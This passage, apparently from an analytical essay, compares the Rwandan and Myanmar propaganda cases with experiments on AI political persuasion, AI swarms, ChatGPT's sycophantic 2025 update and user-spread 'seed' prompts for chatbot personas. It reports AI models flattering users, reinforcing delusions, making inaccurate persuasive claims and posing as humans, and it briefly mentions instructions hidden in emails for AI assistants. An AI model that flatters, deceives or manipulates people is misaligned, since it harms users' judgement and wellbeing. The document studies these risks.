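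The Tutsi and the Rohingya had both suffered mass violence before radio or Facebook was widely used in their countries. Attacks in the decades after Rwanda's independence drove hundreds of thousands of Tutsi abroad. More than 200,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in the early 1990s, when Myanmar had no public internet. In 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online, violence in Rakhine State displaced about 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya.

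In each country, a state-backed armed organisation was ready to do the killing. Rwanda's militias reached down to the villages, where they put up roadblocks and handed out weapons. Myanmar's army had carried out brutal campaigns against minorities for decades. Straus attributes the Rwandan genocide mainly to the civil war, a state able to mobilise people locally, and a long history of classifying them by ethnicity. State backing also changed what the messages meant. When a government's own station urges people to kill their neighbours, they have less reason to fear prison than if a private individual had urged it, and refusing can be more dangerous than taking part.

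The propaganda's effect also varied with local conditions. Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM's effect was about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. It was also weaker where Tutsi made up more of the population. He suggests that educated people could read newspapers with other views, and that attacking a larger minority may have seemed riskier. Both findings are only associations, since neither schooling nor the Tutsi share of the population was randomly assigned.

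### The deaths against the yardstick

The Rwandan genocide's death toll was 5 to 10 percent of the ten million deaths that mark a global catastrophe. RTLM caused far fewer deaths. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative, the station caused about 50,000, or half a percent of the threshold. The true number could be higher, because militias probably did most of the killing and RTLM had its largest effect on them. In Myanmar, the whole campaign killed an estimated 10,000 people, which only reaches the lower mark of Bostrom and Cirkovic's scale, and nobody knows how many of those deaths to attribute to Facebook.

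Rwanda is a small country, though. The killers murdered between 7 and 14 percent of its population in about a hundred days. The same proportion in a country of 100 million would be 7 to 14 million people, so violence of this kind could reach the yardstick without killing a larger share of the population. If a station like RTLM accounted for a tenth of those deaths, as estimated for Rwanda, that would be about a million people.

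### Cutting off the channel

RTLM had two transmitters, and jamming them was technically possible. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, asked other governments to do it. The US Department of Defense put the cost at about $4 million, and the State Department decided against jamming. Opponents also argued that jamming would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and the right to free speech. RTLM stayed on the air until the rebels took power in July.

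Jamming could not have prevented all 50,000 deaths, because most of the killing happened in the first month and the jamming aircraft would have needed time to arrive. The government might also have moved RTLM's broadcasters to Radio Rwanda. But even if jamming had prevented only one in a hundred of those deaths, it would have cost 8,000 dollars per life saved, compared with 80 dollars if it had prevented them all.

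Myanmar's government once blocked Facebook, in Mandalay in July 2014, after a false rape accusation on the site set off riots in which two people died. The riots subsided, but the authorities had also imposed a curfew, so the block may not have been the reason. A nationwide block in 2017 would have cut millions of people off from their relatives and their main source of news. The decision would also have been up to a government whose army was spreading the propaganda, and a block would have made it harder for the Rohingya to tell the world what was happening.

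Removing the worst sources would have cost far less. In August 2018 Facebook took down 18 accounts and 52 pages linked to the military, including Min Aung Hlaing's. Together they had almost 12 million followers and reached a large part of the country. By then, most of the Rohingya had been in Bangladesh for nearly a year. Facebook could have removed the accounts and pages at any time if it had known what they were doing, but finding out required reviewers who could read Burmese. A hundred reviewers, at an assumed 20,000 dollars a year each, would have cost 2 million dollars a year, about 0.005 percent of Facebook's 2017 revenue.

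## Experiments on political persuasion by AI

RTLM and the Burmese army's Facebook pages sent everyone the same message, whereas a language model can talk with millions of people separately at once and answer each person's objections. Researchers have tested how far such conversations change political opinions by choosing at random which participants talk to a persuasive AI. These experiments provide stronger evidence of cause and effect than anyone has for Rwanda or Myanmar, but weaker evidence about consequences, because the participants were paid volunteers who answered survey questions or, at most, gave away part of a one-pound bonus.

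### How far one conversation moves opinion

Most of the experiments have the same basic design. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI that argues for it, and rate it again. If their final ratings average 62 and a control group's average 50, the effect is 12 points. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a lot, so a 12-point effect does not mean that 12 percent of people changed sides.

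The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 19 models argue about 707 issues with 76,977 British adults, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations with an AI model were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues note that the studies with contrary findings were smaller than theirs.

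Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to change. In the same month, *Nature* published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments on voters. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Science in Poland reports that this is about four times the effect of traditional advertising in the two previous presidential elections.

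The team repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and about 2,100 in Poland, and opposition voters moved by up to 10 points. According to Scientific American, the largest shift occurred among 500 people who talked to the AI about a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Few of them can have had firm views on the measure.

David Rand, a senior author of both papers, said that roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched their stated vote, and one in 25 in the US, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). He added that intentions are not votes. Comparing people's answers before and after the conversation gives smaller gains. Harris's share rose by 2.1 points among Americans who talked to the pro-Harris AI, and Trump's rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump AI.

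### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether an AI is better at persuasion than a skilled person, which the evidence above does not show. The researchers matched 6,923 people with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. In the first three of their four experiments, which covered ten British policy issues, the AI moved opinion by about 13 points.

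| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. This raised their persuasive effect by only one point, which could be due to chance. No individual debater's estimated effect reached the AI's average.

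In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The format favored the AI because everyone had to type, and the canvassers could not paste in prepared text or use their voices and faces. Persuaders and listeners were also strangers, so the experiments provide little evidence about how an AI compares with a trusted friend.

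### Why the AI was more persuasive

The AI's main advantage was how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and message length, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

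Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had already found that factual claims mattered more than rhetorical technique. They tested eight different instructions to the models, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found that banning facts and evidence cut the gain in stated votes for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, from 7.2 points to 2.5.

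Coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that should add only half a point, which helps to explain why coaching did so little. But the same figure overestimates the effect of slowing the AI down. With 25 fewer claims, the AI should have lost 7.5 points, but it lost 4.2, so each further claim probably adds less than the one before. Slowing the AI also changed the length and timing of its messages, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of claims.

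Further training can increase a model's persuasive effect more than making the model bigger. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently by OpenAI, differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times the computing power adds only 1.6 points. They also trained a "reward model" on 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change the listener's mind most. A small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could therefore use an open-weight model to build a persuasive AI that no company could switch off.

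Tailoring the argument to the individual helped surprisingly little. Giving the AI information about a person's views, age or party added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailored messages. A campaign would gain more from telling its AI to use plenty of facts than from buying voter data.

### Persuasion and accuracy

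In the *Science* study, 81 percent of the AI's claims were accurate overall, but the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to provide facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. The researchers estimate that an AI using every effective method at once would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation. About 30 percent of those claims would be inaccurate, or between six and seven per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

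False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, and they do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it was no more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that listeners' suspicion of being lied to was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

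Errors can also favour one side. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the AIs supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although Lin and colleagues had told all of them to stick to the facts.

Conversations with AI can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand used them to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and followed participants for two months (cited in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues). Another team found in 2026 that talking to an AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. But in a different 2026 experiment, Costello and colleagues used language models to convince people of conspiracy theories, so whether AI corrects or spreads false beliefs depends on who writes its instructions.

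Correction also works less well on people who distrust the source. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's economic misconceptions and was instructed not to fabricate evidence. It was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was politically biased. Such distrust would also weaken an AI used for propaganda.

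### How quickly the effect fades

After one month, participants in the *Science* study had kept 36 to 42 percent of the change in their opinions. Vargiu and Nai report that voters in the *Nature* study kept about a third.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited much longer, questioning 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

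The change probably fades more slowly over time. A seventh of it was left after ten months, whereas practically none would have been left if people had lost three fifths of it every month. However, this comparison mixes different people and models, and the remaining effect is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

Most of the harm that a single misleading conversation does to people's opinions therefore seems to fade on its own. But an election result depends on what people think on one day, and it may last for years even if their opinions recover.

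### From a paid participant to an electorate

An experiment measures the effect of a conversation on people who have it, but in an election most people never would. Participants in the *Science* study could collect their fee after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average, which suggests that they found the discussion interesting, but they had already signed up to take surveys for money. A voter at home can ignore the message or close the window, and also hears from the other side, friends and the news. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so it is unclear whether a more natural setting would strengthen or weaken the effect.

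A rough estimate of the votes a campaign could gain is

net votes = electorate × share who have the conversation × effect × share of effect left on election day − votes the opponents win back

Suppose 100 million people vote and 5 percent of them talk to one campaign's AI. Suppose also that the effect is two points, close to the American result, and that a third of it remains on election day a month later. The campaign gains about 33,000 votes. If the opposing campaign has an equally good AI and reaches four fifths as many people, it wins back about 27,000, leaving a net gain of about 6,700 votes, or 0.007 percent of the electorate. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

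| Assumption | Votes gained | Net of the opponent's AI |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 33,000 | 6,700 |
| Only 0.5 percent have the conversation | 3,300 | 670 |
| The effect is six points, as in Canada | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| The conversation takes place on election day | 100,000 | 20,000 |

The least certain number is the share of voters who would have the conversation at all. Running the AI costs little, but five million conversations of nine minutes each would take 750,000 hours of voters' time.

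*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that persuading one voter costs 48 to 74 dollars with a language model, including the cost of getting voters to take part, and 100 dollars with traditional methods. The same money would therefore persuade 1.4 to 2.1 times as many people with a language model. That would be a real advantage in a close race, but it would hardly transform politics.

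The estimate is much larger if people already talk to the AI for other reasons. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. Suppose 40 percent of the 100 million voters rely on one assistant, and a slight slant in its answers shifts their vote by one percentage point. That would change 400,000 votes, sixty times the net gain in the first example. Repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading, and no opponent would have access to the same channel. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues similarly warn that power could flow to the companies that build the models.

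*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, also identifies personal contact as the main bottleneck. It argues that people evolved to resist manipulation by strangers, so short conversations should rarely change anything important, but that an AI companion might influence its user as much as an opinionated spouse. The experiments fit the claim about short conversations fairly well, since the effects were large at first and then mostly faded. They did not test the claim about companions, because most of the conversations lasted only a few minutes.

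### Elections in 2026

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations have started using AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Their sources include a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and a September 2026 report by Anthropic on misuse of its models.

Such reports show that the technology is in use, but counting the votes it changes is much harder. A campaign would have to choose at random which voters its AI contacts, then compare their votes with those of similar voters the AI did not contact. Because ballots are secret, the campaign would have to rely on surveys or on differences between whole precincts.

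As of early October 2026, the United States has not held a nationwide election since the *Science* and *Nature* papers appeared. The first will be the midterms on 3 November. A surprising result would be poor evidence that AI had persuaded voters, because many other things influence an election.

### AI swarms

An AI might also influence people without a long conversation, by making an opinion look popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of "swarms", groups of AI agents that work together while posing as people. Its coauthors include Bostrom, the journalist Maria Ressa, and two of the researchers behind the persuasion experiments, Rand and Christopher Summerfield.

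They argue that language models can produce more propaganda without making it less credible, and that people rate falsehoods written by AI as more human-like than those written by humans. The agents in a swarm would also imitate how people behave in groups and adapt to the responses they get.

Suppose 20 people are discussing a new law online and five of them support it. If 30 fake participants join and all support it, support appears to rise from 25 to 70 percent. A reader who would ignore one stranger's argument may still take notice of an apparent majority. Without AI, people would have to run 30 believable characters for months, whereas an AI could do it for very little money. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents coordinated without a person directing them, although they were not trying to influence opinions.

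The case against worrying about swarms is that propagandists already have plenty of content. *Risks from AI persuasion* cites an estimate that people working for the Chinese government wrote about 500 million social media posts, only about 0.5 percent of the total. Goel's study of Twitter found that most posts reach almost nobody. A million more would mostly compete with one another for the same readers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

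This objection is strong against a swarm that only posts, but weaker if its members also like and share each other's posts, because that may lead a platform's ranking system to show the posts to real people. A swarm could also build an audience with harmless content first, as Myanmar's army did on Facebook. Platforms can respond by requiring proof of identity or removing groups of accounts that act together, though such groups are harder to remove when each account writes in its own style.

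Schroeder and colleagues say that the eventual impact of AI swarms is not predetermined. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a follow-up by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), applies the concern to democracy and development in Africa. A useful test would add a known number of AI personas to some online communities but not others, with members' consent, and measure whether opinions change.

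### Kokotajlo's argument about persuasion tools

AI could make people worse at reasoning together, even if it never decides an election. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued this in 2020 in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he labelled as speculation. His examples of such tools included chatbots, recommendation feeds, software that coaches people on how to persuade others, and inputs designed to make an AI switch sides. Attackers now use a crude version of the last when they hide instructions in emails to AI assistants.

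He expected persuasion tools to improve because AI was improving and software can learn from millions of conversations, far more than any human propagandist could have. Ideological movements would use the tools to win converts and keep members loyal. Larger movements would have more money and data to improve their tools, so there might eventually be fewer ideologies, each more powerful and harder to leave. A society divided in this way would be slower to notice and solve its problems, including the dangers of AI, and more prone to revolution, terrorism and war.

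Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve slowly, defences to improve as well, and collective judgement to get worse, but not massively. He gave a 5 percent chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

He thought small improvements could still matter, and gave the example of a tool that makes an idea spread 10 percent better. If each believer convinces 0.95 other people on average (a reproduction number, or R, of 0.95), an idea that starts with one person dies out after reaching about 20. A 10 percent improvement raises R to 1.045, and the idea can keep spreading. But the experiments measured only the effect on the person in the conversation, not whether that person then convinced anyone else, so they provide no estimate of R.

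The later results support several of his predictions. Chatbots became persuasive well before AI could do everything people can, and they seem to be getting more persuasive gradually, by one or two points for each tenfold increase in computing power. He also doubted that true claims would prevail if every side had powerful tools. The finding that false claims persuade about as well as true ones supports this doubt, although the experiments on conspiracy theories show that the tools can also promote true beliefs.

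Kokotajlo was less accurate about how the tools would work. He imagined software that learns which psychological manoeuvre works on each type of person. In the experiments, personal data added very little, and supplying many facts worked better. The coaching software he imagined has been only partly tested. The debaters' tool did not make them significantly more persuasive, but it trained them in advance, while he had in mind advice during the conversation.

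His central claim, that the tools would strengthen ideologies, remains untested. In the experiments, strangers talked to an AI for a few minutes about subjects such as British policy, and most of the effect wore off. If a movement gave its members an AI to talk to every day, it could renew the effect before it faded, and the members might welcome the conversations. Testing the claim would require following such members for years and comparing them with similar people who had no such AI.

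## ChatGPT's flattering update and delusions among users

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, caused the chatbot to flatter users and encourage their bad ideas. OpenAI, its maker, had not intended this, and ChatGPT had no instructions to change people's minds, unlike the AIs in the persuasion experiments. It had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

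Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Besides praising users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

### How training on approval produced flattery

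OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its updates. In the last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

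An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user wants to put her savings into a doubtful business. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w*, then

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

When approval has a weight of 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.66. Raising the weight to 0.4 changes the scores to 0.64 and 0.72. Training would then push the model towards flattery, even though nobody had asked for that and quality still counted for more than approval.

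OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It suspected that several changes had combined badly, although each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users, much as CrowdStrike now does with its security files. Those users liked it, and it did well on the company's automated tests, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it.

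A trial that measures users' approval can't catch a model that has learned to flatter them, because more flattery raises the score. Staged release works well against crashes because a crash is an obvious failure, but the first users to receive this update saw its flattery as an improvement.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering model was in general use for about four days, compared with 78 minutes for CrowdStrike's faulty file.

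The update might have lasted much longer if its flattery had been less obvious. OpenAI expected the change to be so subtle that it did not announce it. But users found the results absurd enough to share, and Willison wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had contacted him about it. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before each release, and to blocking a release over bad behaviour even if user trials go well.

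### What OpenAI's estimates count

Some users had worse problems than bad advice. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary from the time, says that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while, and that the April update made this much worse. It also raises the question of how often this happens, which nobody outside OpenAI could answer.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave a partial answer in October. It estimated the share of weekly users whose conversations showed possible signs of three kinds of trouble. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, which gives these totals:

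| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row, so the total is somewhere between 1.2 million and about 3 million people.

Some of these people are false positives. OpenAI says it has to accept some to catch a useful share of the real cases, and when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector produces many. Suppose 400,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector finds 80 percent of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flags just 0.03 percent of everyone else, that adds 240,000 people. The total is again 560,000, but more than two fifths would be false alarms, and the detector would miss 80,000 real cases.

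Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition, because people also become psychotic or suicidal without using a chatbot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one adult in 200 has an episode of psychosis or mania each year and that each episode lasts eight weeks. About 0.08 percent of adults would then be in an episode in any given week. If a chatbot's users were a cross-section of the population, they would have a rate like OpenAI's even if the chatbot had harmed none of them.

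The chatbot could also make an existing illness worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that experts worry most about this for people with a history of mental health problems. The estimates can't settle the question because they have no comparison group. It would be useful to compare the rate of flagged conversations during the four days of the flattering update with the rates just before and after. A higher rate during the update would suggest that the model's behaviour mattered, although delusions that take weeks to develop would not show up so quickly.

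There is better evidence that ChatGPT often responded badly to people in trouble. In OpenAI's automated grading of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations, the previous version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 27 percent of the time, and the October version 92 percent. Clinicians found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the October version than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. These tests are a poor guide to ordinary conversations, because OpenAI chose cases its models were likely to get wrong.

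The October estimates are now a year old, and OpenAI does not seem to have published newer ones. It warned that they might change substantially as its methods and users changed. More evidence may come from the courts. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that a California court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding.

### What flattery did in experiments

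Experiments can separate cause from coincidence, but so far they have tested milder effects than psychosis. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often AI models flatter users. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but eleven leading AI models sided with them 51 percent of the time on average.

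They then ran three experiments. In two, participants imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the community. In the third, participants discussed a quarrel of their own with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. The table shows how participants who were flattered differed from those who were not.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
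|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply warm or machine-like | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these results, so telling people that an AI wrote the advice would probably not protect them. An exploratory analysis in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint suggests that the effect arose partly because the flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

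The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, and participants reported what they were willing to do, not what they later did. In the imagined quarrels, the comparison reply took the community's side against the participant, so part of the gap may come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than flattery raising it.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed this by including a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without taking sides. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Participants with the flattering AI were no more certain of their views than those with the neutral one. This supports the suspicion about criticism, although the two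 teams asked different questions.

Flattery did lower people's satisfaction with their real-life social interactions. Participants with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. The flattered participants also became nearly as willing to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask people close to them. These effects are small. With one person picked at random from each group, the flattered person would be less satisfied about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The flattered participants spent as much time with other people as before.

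Evidence on dependence is mixed. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues assigned people different kinds of chatbot use and found no significant effect from the kind assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they may have used it more because they were lonely.

Flattery may affect political opinions mainly by preventing conversations with an AI from reducing polarisation. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), ordinary conversations with an AI reduced polarisation compared with a control group, while conversations with a more flattering version had no significant effect. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a single conversation with a flattering AI made people's political views more extreme.

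Users like being flattered, which makes the problem hard to fix. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6 percent preferred to keep using the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Cheng and colleagues found that people also trusted a flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on these preferences, or fears losing customers to one that does, has a reason to keep some of the flattery.

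### Personas that users passed on

Some users went on to spread what their chatbots had written. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez, a writer on the forum LessWrong, described a pattern seen after looking through hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. A user becomes convinced that ChatGPT has "awakened" as a particular persona, then starts posting its writings, which are often about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness. These include "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which store enough about one persona to recreate it elsewhere.

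This much can be observed directly, because the posts are public. Lopez also tried a few seeds herself, and about half worked, even on ChatGPT's newer model. When she replied to readers, she had recorded 115 cases, and she guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. A total of 20,000 would be one in 25,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week that spring.

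Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April. The flattering update came out more than three weeks later, so it can't have started the surge. From the timing, she infers that an earlier update, released on 27 March, was mainly to blame and that a memory feature introduced on 10 April may have contributed.

She is more speculative in claiming that the personas are usually parasites, which harm their users while getting themselves copied. She had few full conversations to examine and could not know how the users would have fared without the personas. She also thought that heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible, and any of these could lead to strange beliefs without a chatbot. Several readers objected to the word "parasite", and one suggested that the users were simply being kind to what they took for a conscious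 being.

It is also unclear how much of this was contagion. Lopez notes that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that some users were upset to find others posting insights they had thought were private. That looks more like broadcast, with OpenAI delivering the same model to everyone and the model drifting towards the same themes with users who encouraged it. Seeds would have added some more cases.

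No estimate of the reproduction number, R, seems to exist, either in Lopez's essay or in *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up by Raymond Douglas that applies ideas from the study of parasites. To illustrate with guessed numbers, suppose 200 people see a user's seed, 5 percent of them try it, it works for half of those, and one in ten of the people it works for then posts seeds of their own. R is then 0.5, so each case that arises independently leads on average to one more before the chain dies out. The total could still climb steeply while the model kept producing independent cases.

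Researchers could measure R by asking users where their persona came from. For an outbreak that has ended, R is the share of cases caught from another person. If 30 of 100 users had started with another person's seed, R would be 0.3.

Lopez saw a clear cooling-off from August 2025, when OpenAI temporarily retired GPT-4o. In the comments on Douglas's essay, a person who had tracked the original cases, apparently Lopez, reported that only about half were still active in December. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI safety thought such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their former number. A persona with an R above one on other models should have kept spreading without GPT-4o, so these impressions fit a broadcast from one model better than a self-sustaining contagion. However, nobody has counted the cases systematically.

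Douglas expected that, if selection was strong, distinct varieties would appear within about a year, each suited to a different way of spreading. He said that if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, that would count against his approach. He also argues that a friendly persona isn't necessarily harmless, because text spreads when people copy it, whether or not it is good for them.

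### Slight effects on many people and severe effects on a few

A chatbot could do the same total harm by influencing everyone slightly or a few people severely, but the slight influence would be harder to notice. Suppose 100 million people ask a chatbot about a quarrel, and its flattery stops one in a hundred from apologizing when they otherwise would have. A million apologies would never be made, and none of the people involved could tell that the chatbot was the reason. If flattery instead drove one user in 100,000 into a delusion, there would be 8,000 victims among 800 million users. Their families would notice, and some would sue, but the cause of each case would still be open to doubt.

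Researchers need different evidence for small average shifts and for rare crises. Ibrahim and colleagues detected a small shift in the average with 1,364 participants, but a trial of that size is nearly useless for studying rare crises. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07 percent, only about one participant would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a trial would need about 34,000 people in each of two groups.

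A slight effect on everyone can also produce severe effects in a few. Suppose people's tendency to lose touch with reality follows a bell curve, and those more than three standard deviations above the average are in crisis. That is about 1.1 million out of 800 million people. If a chatbot moves everyone up by a fifth of a standard deviation, about the size of the effect on social satisfaction, the number in crisis rises to about 2 million, even though nearly everyone feels much the same as before. No experiment has shown that flattery shifts this tendency at all, and it may affect only people who are already ill. The example shows only that a small average effect doesn't rule out serious harm.

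Losses would have to average $12,500 for each of 800 million users to reach the ten-trillion-dollar yardstick. Nobody has estimated the actual loss, but nothing in the experiments suggests an effect that large on a typical user.

### What withdrawing a model can undo

OpenAI runs GPT-4o on its own servers, so it could replace the model for everyone in about a day without asking users to do anything. It could not have done this with an open-weight model.

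The rollback restored the previous version along with its faults. People had reported delusions before the April update, and if Lopez is right about the 27 March update, OpenAI may have returned users to the version that started the surge in personas.

Text that users have already posted also remains online. One of Lopez's readers reported recreating the same persona on models from several other companies. Developers may train future models on text from the web, and some of the posts were apparently meant to influence that training. Lopez recommends that companies filter out such material, but Douglas expects filtering to favour texts that are harder to recognise.

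OpenAI also cannot take back advice that people have acted on. In the persuasion experiments, most of the effect on political views faded within months, but someone who left a partner or stopped taking medicine because a chatbot approved may not be able to go back to how things were.

Withdrawing a model can hurt people too. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, reports that users used to a certain kind of affection could become distressed when the AI's behaviour changed. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, some users grieved as if they had lost a friend or partner, and others campaigned for its return. OpenAI restored it within days.

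## The run on Silicon Valley Bank

A bank can fail because its customers hear accurate news and respond to it sensibly. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank that served technology start-ups, tried to withdraw $42 billion in about eight hours. Regulators closed the bank the next morning.

### How a bank run works

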